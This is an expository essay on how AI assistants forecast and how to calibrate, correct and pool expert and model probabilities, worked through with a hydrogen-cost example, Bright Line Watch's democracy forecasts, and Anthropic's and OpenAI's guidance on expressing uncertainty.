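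AI systems are also weak on conditional questions, which take the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Alexander reports that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute told Alexander they expected this ability to improve gradually as models get smarter. They would not guess how it now compares with an average smart person's, but thought it was still worse than a top superforecaster's. On the hydrogen question, the engineers' best contribution was a pair of estimates of what hydrogen would cost if power does or doesn't get cheap. The assistant may forecast electricity prices better than the engineers do, but it has no good reason to replace those two estimates with its own.

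Neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus compares AI systems with domain experts on the experts' own subject. Because AI systems have matched superforecasters, a well-equipped assistant is probably better than most experts at short-range questions about elections or economic figures, where specialists have struggled to beat simple rules. Matching superforecasters is much weaker evidence of how an assistant would compare on questions where specialists know something that outsiders can't look up.

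### Getting a probability out of a model

The scores so far are averages over many forecasts. A user with one question also needs to know how far to trust the probability the assistant gives them. The three common ways to get a probability from a language model measure different things.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. The model's stated confidence is the probability or degree of certainty it gives in its answer, such as "about 35%" or "fairly likely". This method works in any chat program, and the model can reason about the question first. But the model produces this estimate in the same way as the rest of its text, so a change of wording can change it.

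A developer can also get a forecast from token probabilities. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the prompt asks for a yes or no, the probability of "yes" can serve as the forecast. Many chat products hide these probabilities. They are also of little use after the model has written out its reasoning and reached a conclusion. After "so the target is out of reach", the next word will almost certainly be "no", even if the reasoning supported only a 70% chance of missing the target.

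The third way is repeated sampling, in which you ask the same question many times and count the answers. This is useful for facts, because a model is more likely to be right if it gives the same boiling point ten times out of ten than if it gives six different ones. For forecasts, counting yeses and noes is misleading. A model that consistently estimates a 30% chance of $2 hydrogen should answer "no" every time, and the count would then suggest a chance of zero.

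Asking the assistant for a probability on several runs and averaging the answers is better than relying on one run. Suppose two runs give 20% and 50%. If the event happens, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.64 and 0.25, which average 0.445, while the averaged forecast of 35% scores 0.4225. If it doesn't happen, the two runs' scores average 0.145 and the 35% forecast scores 0.1225. The averaged forecast is better by 0.0225 either way. Alur and colleagues found that single runs were unstable and that a plain average was hard to beat. When they asked a model to read all the forecasts and choose a final figure, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the average.

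The spread between a model's repeated forecasts of the same event shows how unstable its answers are, but it is a poor measure of how uncertain the event is. If ten runs all return 50%, the spread is zero even though the event is as likely to happen as not.

### Whether a stated 80% means 80%

Researchers measure a model's calibration the same way they measure a human forecaster's. They group its answers by stated probability, then compare that probability with the share of answers in the group that were correct. In a well-calibrated model, the two are close in every group. A common summary is the average gap between them, with larger groups counting for more.

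An assistant's confidence in its forecasts needs to be checked separately from its confidence in its factual answers. Confidence in a factual answer is about whether the assistant has the right answer, and researchers can mark thousands of these in an afternoon. A forecast would be uncertain even to someone who knew everything there is to know today, and researchers can't mark it until the outcome is known. An assistant may be rightly 95% sure that an electrolyser uses about 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen, but that is no reason to trust it when it is 95% sure what hydrogen will cost in 2035.

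Post-training, in which developers use human ratings and other feedback to turn a text predictor into an assistant, can damage calibration. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4's token probabilities on exam questions were close to calibrated before post-training and clearly worse after it. Alur and colleagues found that models' forecasts stay too close to 50%. An event with a true probability of 85% might get a forecast of 60%, which adds 0.0625 to the expected Brier score. Models also gave 95% to things that were already certain, on the grounds that something unexpected might happen. Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings is the cause, but they did not test this by comparing models before and after that training.

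Other evidence is less clear. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave 202 Metaculus questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found the models' forecasts reasonably well calibrated. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, says that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

These findings can all be true. With 202 questions sorted into ten groups, each group has about 20. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns a probability of 80% to each of 20 events, the share that happens can still range from about 60% to almost 100%. A study of that size would detect the gross overconfidence of some human experts but could easily miss forecasts that are moderately too close to 50%. The systems also differ, and a model's forecasts can be too cautious on most questions and much too confident on a few.

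The usual remedy for overly cautious forecasts is to push them away from 50%. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 60% into 69% and 90% into 99%. This improves the forecasts if the model was too cautious, but if its 90% was already right, a user who faces a 10% risk would be told it is about 1%. A developer should make this correction only after scoring the same assistant, with the same search tools and prompt, on at least a few hundred resolved questions. Applying a correction learned from three-month forecasts to a nine-year forecast is a guess.

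### Cheap checks for consistency

The assistant, or someone testing it, can find some errors before the outcome is known by asking related questions in separate conversations and checking whether the probabilities are consistent. For example, the probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't should add up to 100%. The conversations need to be separate because a model that can see its earlier answer of 35% will subtract it from 100%.

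| Check | Hydrogen example | What should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | "Will it cost less than $2?" and "Will the price be under $2?" | The answers differ no more than repeated runs of one wording do |
| Negate | "Less than $2?" and "$2 or more?" | The answers add up to 100% |
| Lengthen the horizon | "Less than $2 in any year up to 2030?", then 2035, then 2040 | The probability never falls |
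| Loosen the target | "Less than $2?" and "Less than $3?" | The second is at least as likely |
| Rebuild from parts | The chance of cheap power, and the chance of $2 hydrogen with and without it | The parts combine to give the direct forecast |

The wording of the horizon check matters because a tester who overlooks it could mark a sensible forecast as an error. The chance that something has happened at least once *by* a given year can't fall as the year gets later, but the chance that hydrogen costs less than $2 *in* a particular year can, since electricity prices could go back up.

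When a forecast fails a consistency check, the assistant can often repair it. Suppose it gives a 35% chance that hydrogen will cost less than $2 and a 75% chance that it will cost $2 or more, which add up to 110%. Subtracting five points from each gives 30% and 70%. This improves the forecast slightly, lowering the sum of the two Brier scores by 0.005 whichever outcome occurs. A bigger failure, such as giving a 40% chance that the price will fall below $2 by 2030 but a 25% chance that it will do so by 2035, calls for more research, because at least one of those numbers must be badly off and the assistant can't work out which from arithmetic alone.

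Karger and colleagues included a harder task in ForecastBench's original design. Models had to give probabilities for all four combinations of two events happening or not, such as a recession and a record-high stock market. The four probabilities have to add up to 100%, and they should also reflect that a recession makes a record high less likely.

Passing all these checks does not prove that a forecaster is accurate. Someone who answers 50% to every question and its negation passes the second check perfectly, and so does a model that repeats the same wrong projection every time.

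### Inherited opinion

If analysts wrote for years that hydrogen costs would soon collapse, a model trained on their reports may forecast the same collapse even if nobody shows it a projection in the conversation. An assistant that agrees with the experts may therefore have inherited their mistake rather than independently confirmed their forecast.

The same problem is visible when models copy market prices. Researchers could measure the copying because they knew exactly which price each model had seen. In the Financial Times test that Good Judgment describes, an AI system matched the market's accuracy on US interest-rate decisions, but according to its explanations, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. An official who took its forecast as support for the market's would have been misled, but could have discovered this by reading the explanations. When a model's opinion comes from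 its training, its explanation may not mention that source.

The evidence that this happens with expert forecasts is indirect. Schneider and Schramm let groups of three models read one another's forecasts and revise their own. Groups of different models improved by about 4%, but groups of three copies of the same model did not improve, perhaps because the copies shared the same errors and so could not correct one another. Forecasts about AI provide similar evidence. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters said in summer 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In September, OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Quanta Magazine reported. The AI systems may have absorbed the humans' scepticism, or both may have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same evidence. Either way, the AI forecast did not give users an independent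 check on the human one.

Combining the forecasts from Bridgewater's system with the market price produced more accurate forecasts than the market price alone, which would be impossible if the system had only repeated what traders already believed. AI forecasts can therefore contain new information, most plausibly when the system has searched for recent facts and worked through them. A second forecast adds more when its errors are less correlated with those of the first.

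Before an assistant offers its own forecast as a second view, it can check whether the figure came from earlier expert forecasts. One test is to get a forecast with search turned off and compare it with published projections from different years. If the assistant's cost estimate for 2050 is close to the one BloombergNEF held before more than tripling it, the assistant is probably repeating an old forecast that the experts themselves have dropped. Asking another company's model is a weaker test, because that model will have been trained on many of the same reports.

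The assistant can also test its forecast by building the estimate from its parts. Power at the official's hydroelectric plant costs 1.5 cents a kilowatt-hour, so the electricity for a kilogram of hydrogen costs about 75 cents. That leaves $1.25 for the electrolyser, its upkeep and the interest on the loan. The assistant can look up what those cost now and work out how far they would have to fall. If its direct forecast was 60% but the calculation requires electrolysers cheaper than any manufacturer has made, the 60% probably came from the projections it had read, and the assistant should rely on the calculation instead.

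## Working out how much weight an expert forecast deserves

The assistant may now have several estimates for one event, such as the experts' forecast, a baseline and its own estimate. To combine them into a single probability, it first corrects each estimate for the errors in that source's past forecasts, then decides how much weight to give each one. People often skip this correction and give a biased expert a low weight, even if the expert usually gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

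### Correcting one source

Correcting a source's forecasts by its past errors is called recalibration. Subtracting a fixed number of percentage points doesn't work. If an expert's forecasts run 23 points too high on average, the same subtraction turns a forecast of 10% into −13%. Forecasters avoid this by working in log-odds:

L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2 and 10% has about −2.2. Any log-odds, however large or small, convert back to a probability between 0 and 100%. The correction is then a straight line:

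L(corrected) = a + b × L(stated)

| a | b | 20% becomes | 50% becomes | 90% becomes | Suits forecasts that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 50% | 90% | need no correction |
| −1 | 1 | 8% | 27% | 77% | run too high |
| 0 | 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 75% | are overconfident |
| 0 | 2 | 6% | 50% | 99% | are too timid |
| −1.27 | 0 | 22% | 22% | 22% | have no discrimination, where the base rate is 22% |

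The first row means adopting the expert's forecast and the last means ignoring it. When b is 0, the expert's number drops out and a should be the log-odds of the base rate, so the resulting forecast is the base rate rather than 50%.

Two groups from earlier show how much b can vary. Events that the overconfident experts in Tetlock's book rated 90% likely happened about 70% of the time, so b is about 0.4 if a is 0. Events that the underconfident Canadian intelligence analysts rated 75% likely happened about 90% of the time, which makes b about 2 under the same assumption. Each estimate of b comes from a single point on a calibration curve, so neither is precise.

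With a longer list of past forecasts, a developer can estimate a and b by logistic regression, which finds the values that make the actual outcomes most probable. Short records give poor estimates. Suppose an expert has made ten forecasts and two of the events happened. Even if the developer knew b, the standard error of a would be about 0.8. If the developer then corrected a forecast to 50%, the right probability could easily be 31% or 69%.

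One remedy is to apply only part of the measured shift. If s is the standard error of a, and t is the typical size of the bias among experts of this kind, the fraction to apply is t²/(t² + s²). With t = 1, the fraction is about 61% for ten forecasts. Sixty-nine unrelated forecasts could reduce s to about 0.3 and raise the fraction to about 92%. The developer has to guess t, but applying the whole shift doesn't avoid guessing, because it assumes that t is very large.

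### Political scientists on threats to democracy

Bright Line Watch, which regularly surveys political scientists about the state of American democracy, has a long enough forecasting record to assess. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compares forecasts from four of its surveys with what happened. It covers 69 events that would be bad for democracy, such as election disputes leading to violence that kills more than ten people. On average, 254 experts forecast each event. The average probability they gave was about 45%, and 22% of the events happened.

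| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Individual experts, as stated | 0.20 |
| Median expert, as stated | 0.17 |
| Always 22% | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, corrected | 0.14 |
| Median expert, corrected | 0.10 |

(The figure for "always 22%" is the uncertainty term from Murphy's formula, 0.22 × 0.78.)

If the assistant had copied the median expert, it would have done no better than someone who gave every event the base rate of 22%, and copying a typical individual expert would have been worse. The political scientists still knew something about threats to democracy, because their median forecast, once corrected, was much more accurate than the base rate. That would have been impossible if they couldn't tell which events were more likely.

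Little reports that only one of the 40 events with a median below 50% happened, while 13 of the 16 with a median above 75% did. The overall rate of 22% implies that 15 events happened in total, so about one of the 13 events in between must have happened. Events that the median expert gave a 60% or 70% chance therefore almost never happened, although those given 85% usually did.

Little corrected the medians with a flexible curve, which lowers 70% to 41% and 50% to 14%. A straight line through those two points, which is only an illustration of the curve, has an a of about −1.8 and a b of about 1.7. The negative a means that the medians were too high, and a b above 1 means that they were also too close together. On this line, 30% becomes 4%, while 90% falls only to 87%. The fitted curve also leaves very high medians almost unchanged.

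A different line fits the individual forecasts. Forecasts below 10% averaged 5%, and those events happened 3% of the time. Events given more than 90% happened 61% of the time. If the forecasts above 90% averaged 95%, a line through the two points has *a* ≈ −1.5 and *b* ≈ 0.7. Individual experts were therefore overconfident as well as pessimistic, while their median forecast was pessimistic and underconfident. Taking the median of hundreds of forecasts removes most of the extreme ones, including those that were right.

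An assistant has to know whether a forecast is the median of a group or one person's estimate. If a news story quotes one political scientist who is 95% sure that something terrible will happen, the line for medians would change this to 96%, but the line for individuals would change it to 61%.

### Limits of the correction

Little fitted the curve to the same 69 events used to score it, so the error of 0.10 is probably lower than the experts would achieve on new events. The same problem can make a cruder correction look even better. If we replace each median with the share of events that happened in its band (below 50%, 50–75% or above 75%), the error falls to about 0.06, but this correction assumes that the true probability jumps from about 8% to 81% as the median passes 75%. We shouldn't expect the next survey to repeat that jump in the same place. A fairer test would fit the correction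 to three of the surveys and score it on the fourth, repeating this until each survey has been used for scoring.

The "always 22%" rule also benefits from hindsight, since nobody knew the rate beforehand. But it has only one fitted number, so it can't match chance patterns in the data as easily as a flexible curve can.

The 69 events are also related, so they carry less information than 69 separate tests would. In the October 2024 survey, the experts' average forecast was 44%, but only 11% of the events happened. Two of the three events that did not happen despite a median forecast above 75% came from that survey. They were Trump attacking the late shift towards Democrats as officials counted mail votes, and Trump encouraging violence or intimidation during voting or counting. Both would have been more likely if he had been losing, but he won, and that single result may have made several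 forecasts look too pessimistic. Little acknowledges that related events make significance tests difficult, but is reasonably confident that the pessimism is real because it is large and appears in every survey.

The record also covers only bad events, because the surveys asked about just nine neutral ones, too few to analyse. The experts may be pessimistic about democracy, or they may overestimate the chance of any event that a survey asks about. We can't tell which from this record, so the assistant should correct only the probability of the bad event, however the question is worded. Suppose the experts give a 50% chance that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, will keep the job. Removal is the bad event, so the assistant should correct the 50% chance of removal to 14%, which leaves an 86% chance of staying. Applying the formula to the chance of staying would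 wrongly reduce that chance to 14%.

Keeping only the better experts may not remove the pessimism. Specialists in American politics had the lowest errors and were the least pessimistic group, but they still overestimated by almost 20 points. Respondents from outside political science and those who gave American democracy the lowest ratings barely beat someone who always says 50%. People who had answered ten or more surveys did better than those who had answered one or two.

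But about 54 of the 69 events didn't happen, so anyone who gave every event a lower probability would have scored better, even without knowing more about which events to expect. Choosing the experts who rate American democracy highly would also mean choosing experts by their opinions. Correcting the whole group's median is safer, at least until someone shows that the specialists still have an advantage after each group is corrected separately.

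### Corrected experts, forecasters and AI in 2026

In July 2026, Bright Line Watch applied the correction to forecasts from a survey of 568 political scientists. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares the corrected forecasts with those of the Metaculus community and three AI forecasting systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. All three systems have ranked near the top of Metaculus tournaments against hundreds of humans and other AI systems.

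The sources broadly agreed on four of the six questions that all of them answered. For example, all of them put the chance that the president would suspend habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court) in 2027–2028 at 4–11%. They disagreed about whether two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede after the November 2026 midterms. The corrected expert forecast was 14% and Metaculus's was 17%, while Preseen's was 26%, FutureSearch's 37% and Mantic's 42%. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) notes that the forecasts were made at different times. Mantic's dated from 16 June and Metaculus's from 11 August, but there was no election between those dates that could explain the gap.

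Metaculus lists only two earlier periods, 2021–2022 and 2023–2024, and the answer was "no" for both. Laplace's rule, a traditional way to estimate a probability from a tiny sample, adds one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to the count. That makes one "yes" in four, or 25%, which is between the two camps' forecasts.

Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the midterms, according to Concord Monitor's *A national rebuke to Trump, Republicans* (2026). Rothschild's *Why The Election Denial Movement Sputtered Out in 2026* (2026) describes little organised effort to contest the results and suggests that the scale of the Republican defeat may be one reason. In Alaska's Senate race, the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan, conceded on 24 November, a day after the state certified the result (Hanson, *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes*, 2026). The Trump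 administration had by then dropped a lawsuit to block certification (Hutzler, *GOP’s Sullivan concedes Senate race after Alaska certifies Peltola’s win*, 2026).

All this fits the lower forecasts but doesn't settle the question. Political Wire's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report suggesting that failures to concede may be more frequent than ever. The Metaculus question counts only competitive races for governor or senator. The site generally can't resolve such a question as "no" until its period ends, in this case on 31 December.

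Even a clear "no" would be only weak evidence about whom to trust. The corrected expert forecast would have a Brier score of 0.02, and the middle AI forecast would have one of 0.14. But the expert forecast put the probability of "no" at 86% and the AI forecast put it at 63%, a ratio of only about 1.4. Someone who started with no preference between the two sources should end up 58% confident that the experts are the better one. And if the size of the defeat discouraged candidates from contesting the results, a closer election might have produced several refusals.

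### When a disagreement is about a fact

Some of the biggest differences between the Metaculus and AI forecasts came from different interpretations of events that had already happened. The correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecasts was only 0.30 on 26 questions about 2025–2026, compared with 0.88 on 38 questions about 2027–2028, which were still in the future.

One of the questions for 2025–2026 was whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post. Metaculus gave this a 7% probability, while two AI systems, FutureSearch and Preseen, gave 99% and 100%. The AI systems had found that Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress within six months of leaving active duty, which met the question's criteria. Bright Line Watch reports that Metaculus then resolved the question as "yes". An assistant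 that averaged 7% and 99% would have given a 53% probability to an event that was already on record.

The AI systems weren't always right about such things. Preseen gave a 98% chance that a state had repealed its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while FutureSearch gave 61% and Metaculus 3%. Bright Line Watch examined the AI systems' evidence and didn't find it strong enough to recommend a "yes". So when two sources' forecasts are far apart, the assistant should look for a factual disagreement and check the fact before averaging them.

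The same survey includes a forecast that can't be reliably corrected. The experts gave a 27% chance that, if a losing candidate refused to concede, either that candidate or nobody would be in office by the end of January 2027. Bright Line Watch thinks this is probably too high as well, but has no past conditional forecasts to base a correction on. If we applied the line for medians anyway, 27% would become 3%. Nobody knows which figure is closer, or whether the experts overestimate the chance that an attempt would succeed as much as they overestimate the chance of an attempt.

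The official's assistant has this problem with the hydrogen engineers. Their outright forecasts of the price may have been too low because they expected cheap electricity. A forecast of the price if electricity is cheap wouldn't contain that error, so correcting for it would introduce a new one.

### Two sources with overlapping errors

Once the assistant has corrected its sources, it can combine them. The mathematics is simplest for estimates of a quantity, such as the cost of hydrogen in dollars. Let s₁ be the typical size of the experts' errors, s₂ the typical size of the assistant's, and r the correlation between the two. If the experts get weight w and the assistant gets 1 − w, the average squared error of the combined estimate is

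w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s₁·s₂

This is smallest when

w = (s₂² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

Suppose the experts' estimates are typically off by $1.50 a kilogram and the assistant's by $1.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on experts | Typical error with that weight | Typical error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | $0.83 | $0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | $0.98 | $1.09 |
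| 0.67 | 0 | $1.00 | $1.15 |

If the experts say $3 and the assistant says $5, the best combined estimate is $4.38 when their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0) and $4.71 when r is 0.5. In the last row the experts get no weight, even though they are as accurate as before. The less accurate source becomes useless once r reaches s₂/s₁, the smaller error divided by the larger.

Errors the assistant inherited from the experts' reports raise r, and so reduce what it gains by adding the experts' forecast to its own. That favours the assistant's estimate only if it is more accurate than the experts'. If the experts' errors were smaller, then by the same formula the assistant should drop its own estimate and use theirs.

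If r is higher still, the best weight becomes negative. At r = 0.8 it is −0.24, which means moving the estimate away from the experts'. This can be correct in theory, since a large shared error shows up more strongly in the worse source. In practice it requires knowing r very precisely, and it would be foolish for an assistant to do this based on a rough guess, so zero is a sensible minimum weight.

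The formula assumes that each source's errors average out to zero. If both sources underestimate the cost of hydrogen by $2 on average, any weighted average of their forecasts will too, so the assistant has to remove any bias first.

In the formula, r is the correlation between the two sources' errors, not their forecasts. The 0.88 correlation between Metaculus's forecasts and the AI systems' forecasts doesn't show that they make the same mistakes, since two perfect forecasters would agree on everything and make no errors. To estimate r, a developer needs resolved questions that both sources had forecast.

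Estimating the correlation takes many questions. If the true correlation is 0.5, a sample of ten could easily give an estimate anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86. With the error sizes above, the calculated best weight on the experts would then range from 34% to −43%.

### Pooling forecasts of cheap hydrogen

Nobody has a record from which to estimate a, b or r for the official's question, whether hydrogen in the region will cost less than $2 in 2035. The assistant still has to combine the estimates it has. In an invented example, the experts say 60%, a rule that extends the past cost trend gives 25%, and the assistant's own estimate is 35%.

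Because these are probabilities of a single event, the assistant can average their log-odds:

L(pooled) = w₁L(p₁) + w₂L(p₂) + w₃L(p₃)

The weights add up to 1. The log-odds are 0.41 for the experts' forecast, −1.10 for the trend and −0.62 for the assistant's forecast. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in that order, the weighted average is −0.65, which converts to a probability of 34%. Raising the experts' weight to 0.5 and lowering the other two to 0.3 and 0.2 gives 44%.

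Averaging the percentages directly gives almost the same answers, 35% and 44.5%. The choice of method matters more when one forecast is extreme. Forecasts of 1% and 50% average 25.5% as percentages but about 9% in log-odds. A forecast of exactly 0% has log-odds of minus infinity and would make the pooled forecast zero regardless of the others, so the assistant should cap extreme forecasts before pooling them.

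The difference between 34% and 44% has little effect on accuracy. If 44% is the right probability, answering 34% adds 0.10², or 0.01, to the expected Brier score, whereas correcting the political scientists' median lowered its error by 0.07. The difference can matter more for a decision. If the bus contract makes sense only when the chance of cheap hydrogen is at least 40%, the choice of weights determines whether the town should sign.

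The assistant should then ask why it wanted to give the experts a low weight. If the reason is that their cost forecasts run too low, the assistant can correct that bias directly. If it guesses that a is −1 and b is 1, the experts' 60% becomes 36%. The first set of weights then gives a pooled forecast of 30% and the second gives 32%, so the choice of weights hardly matters. The guess about a now matters more, which the assistant can investigate by comparing more of the field's old cost forecasts with actual costs.

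An assistant that makes this correction shouldn't also give the experts less weight for the same misses, because that would penalise them twice for one fault. A low weight is appropriate when the experts' forecasts are noisy or add little to the other sources.

### Weights without a record

Equal weighting is the main alternative to choosing weights by judgement. It needs no estimates, so bad estimates can't distort it. If two sources have errors of the same size, equal weights are also the best possible, whatever the correlation between them. In the example with errors of $1.50 and $1, an equal average beats the assistant's own estimate only if r is below 0.25.

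On the hydrogen question, weighting the experts' forecast, the assistant's own estimate and the trend equally gives 39%. But if the assistant formed its estimate mostly by reading the experts' reports, the first two are closer to one source than two. Giving each of them a quarter of the weight and the trend half gives 35%. Three reports that rely on the same cost model should likewise share one source's weight, or any group could gain influence just by publishing more often.

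I would merge sources that repeat one another, then start from equal weights. I would change the weights only for a reason that would have seemed good before anyone saw the forecasts, such as a scored record on similar questions or relevant information that the other sources lack. The assistant can then recalculate with two or three other reasonable sets of weights. If they all lead to the same decision, it can stop there. If not, an hour spent researching electrolyser costs will probably help more than an hour spent adjusting the weights.

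### Pushing a pooled forecast towards the extremes

An average can be too cautious even when every source is well calibrated. Suppose the industry's base rate for meeting cost targets like this one is 20%. An engineer knows that manufacturers have large electrolyser orders, and a grid planner knows that cheap power contracts are on the way, but neither knows the other's evidence. Each piece of evidence triples the odds, from 1:4 to 3:4, so each person forecasts 43%. Their average is also 43%, but someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by nine and forecast 69%.

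Whether this applies depends on why the forecasters differ from one another. Tetlock and colleagues explain that simple averaging is enough when forecasters have roughly the same information and make random errors in turning it into probabilities. When they have different information, better methods look at how far each one has moved from a shared starting point, which is often the base rate. A simple version is

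L(pooled) = L(base rate) + d × (average L − L(base rate))

With d = 1 this is an ordinary average. In the example, d = 2 recovers the correct 69%.

Many people would push the forecast away from 50% instead, which here would lower it from 43% to 36%. That is the wrong direction, because both experts had good news about hydrogen costs and their forecasts were below 50% only because the base rate was so low.

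The b of 1.7 for the political scientists' median also pushes forecasts away from 50%, combined with a downward shift, and it was estimated from 69 results. There are no such results for the hydrogen forecasts. The experts, the trend and the assistant also draw on much of the same cost data, so their forecasts are not separate pieces of evidence, unlike the engineer's and the planner's. If the assistant used a d of 1.5 to push its pooled forecasts away from 50%, 34% would become 27% and 44% would become 41%. It would sound surer that hydrogen will stay expensive without having learned anything new, so it should leave d at 1 on this question.

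## Writing the answer the user sees

The official will see only a few sentences, not the corrections and weights behind the assistant's estimate. Because they may act on those sentences, a sound estimate can still lead to a bad decision if the answer leaves out what they need to use it.

### What goes into the answer

The assistant should give the experts' forecast, how such forecasts have turned out, its own estimate, why the two differ, and what would change its estimate. For hydrogen, it would give the Department of Energy's projection alongside the 2022 tournament's forecasts, which were far too low. It would then put the chance of costs below $2 at about one in three, explaining that this allows for similar errors, and add that cheaper power would raise that chance.

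An official who reads all this can disagree with part of it. For example, if they think the 2022 forecasts are a poor guide to the department's forecasts, they can undo the correction and move back towards the department's figure. Given just "about one in three", they could only accept the number or ignore it.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking FutureSearch's forecasting system whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It answered 7% and gave four reasons, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness. It also suggested asking about a smaller reduction. A reader who knows of a better spray can see which part of the forecast to change. But the explanation Alexander quotes doesn't include anyone's record of forecasting medical progress 14 years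 ahead, which a reader needs to judge how far to trust the 7%.

The assistant should round its estimate. Reasonable choices of weights and corrections gave anything from 30% to 44%, so "34%" would be falsely precise. If 34% were exactly right, answering 33% would add only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. Alexander expects people to accept an oddly exact figure such as 11% from an AI, even though they would call it fake if a human gave it, because science fiction has taught them that machines think that way. If so, the exact figure would lead users to trust the forecast more than they should. The assistant should take more care when rounding small probabilities, because a 1% risk and a 5% risk can call for quite different precautions.

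Sometimes the assistant should leave out a numerical estimate. An official who asks how an electrolyser works doesn't need a price forecast, and some people don't want to know the odds. Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude gives the example of a patient who wants to explore a difficult diagnosis without hearing how likely a treatment is to work. A question like "Will hydrogen take off?" has no single probability until "take off" is defined, so the assistant should state a definition or ask for one. If its estimate only repeats a published projection, it should credit the publisher.

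Difficulty alone is a poor reason for the assistant to withhold a forecast. If it knows almost nothing beyond how often similar targets have been met, it can give that rate and tell the user that it is only a base rate.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), a description of the character and behaviour it wants. *Claude's Constitution* asks for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. It says Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should disagree with experts when it has good reason to. It calls deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice".

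They also worry that, because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They therefore want it to be wary of promoting its opinions and to help people reason for themselves, though it may still share its views and say when a claim is false.

In August 2026, OpenAI updated its equivalent, the Model Spec, to clarify how assistants should handle unsupported premises and to add a section on being clear about capabilities and limits (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). In October it reorganised the document around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Two of them matter most here. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about,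 and human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

Under the version from a year earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant was to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does. By default it was to use everyday phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer explicitly asked for them. On contested subjects it was to be balanced but avoid false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists.

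In the hydrogen case, the evidence points away from the official forecast. The Department of Energy's projection implies a narrow yes, but the assistant's estimate is "probably not". Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should give its own estimate, because a government department's position is no reason to express more confidence than the evidence supports. OpenAI's 2025 rules led to much the same answer, because they treated deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a form of lying. The official would read the projection differently after learning that earlier ones had been far too low, so the assistant would have to mention those errors.

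The two sets of rules differed more on the form of the answer. The constitution's passage on honesty contains no preference between words and numbers. Under OpenAI's 2025 default, the assistant would have answered "probably not", which could mean 10% or 45%, and a town might reasonably act differently on each. An official who asks "what are the chances?" is arguably asking for a number. If the official asks only "will it happen?", the assistant can answer in words and offer a figure.

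In 2025, OpenAI also ranked possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking works for questions like the population of Paraguay, one of OpenAI's examples, but works badly for forecasts. If "probably not, about one in three" counts as a hedged wrong answer whenever the event happens, a perfectly calibrated assistant would rank below one that gave no answer on a third of such questions. The Brier score avoids this problem because it measures the accuracy of the probabilities over many questions.

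Neither company's rules specify how far an assistant should move from an official forecast. Askell and Carlsmith let Claude judge what counts as "good reason". A scored record of errors on similar questions is about as good a reason as an assistant will find, but general suspicion of government departments isn't one. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents intend.

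### What the official has to decide

A probability is useful to the official only if it bears on a decision. Suppose the town can keep space at its bus depot for a hydrogen filling station. Keeping the space costs 5, in whatever unit the town budgets in, and lacking it if hydrogen becomes cheap would cost 20. If p is the chance of cheap hydrogen, giving up the space has an expected cost of 20p, so the town should keep it when

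20p > 5, or p > 25%

The two sets of weights in "Working out how much weight an expert forecast deserves" gave 34% and 44%. Keeping the space saves the town 1.8 on average at 34% and 3.8 at 44%, so the official doesn't need to hear about the dispute over weights. Even someone who trusted only the trend rule's 25% would lose nothing by keeping the space, because the two choices cost the same at 25%.

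Often the assistant won't know the costs. It can still tell the official that, at a one-in-three chance, an option is worth keeping if it costs less than a third of what the town would lose without it. The official knows the budget and can compare the two amounts. This also leaves the decision with the official, which both developers say they want.

Other decisions do depend on the weights. The bus contract made sense only above 40%, which is between the two estimates, so the assistant should tell the official that the answer depends on how far to trust the experts, and suggest what to find out before signing.

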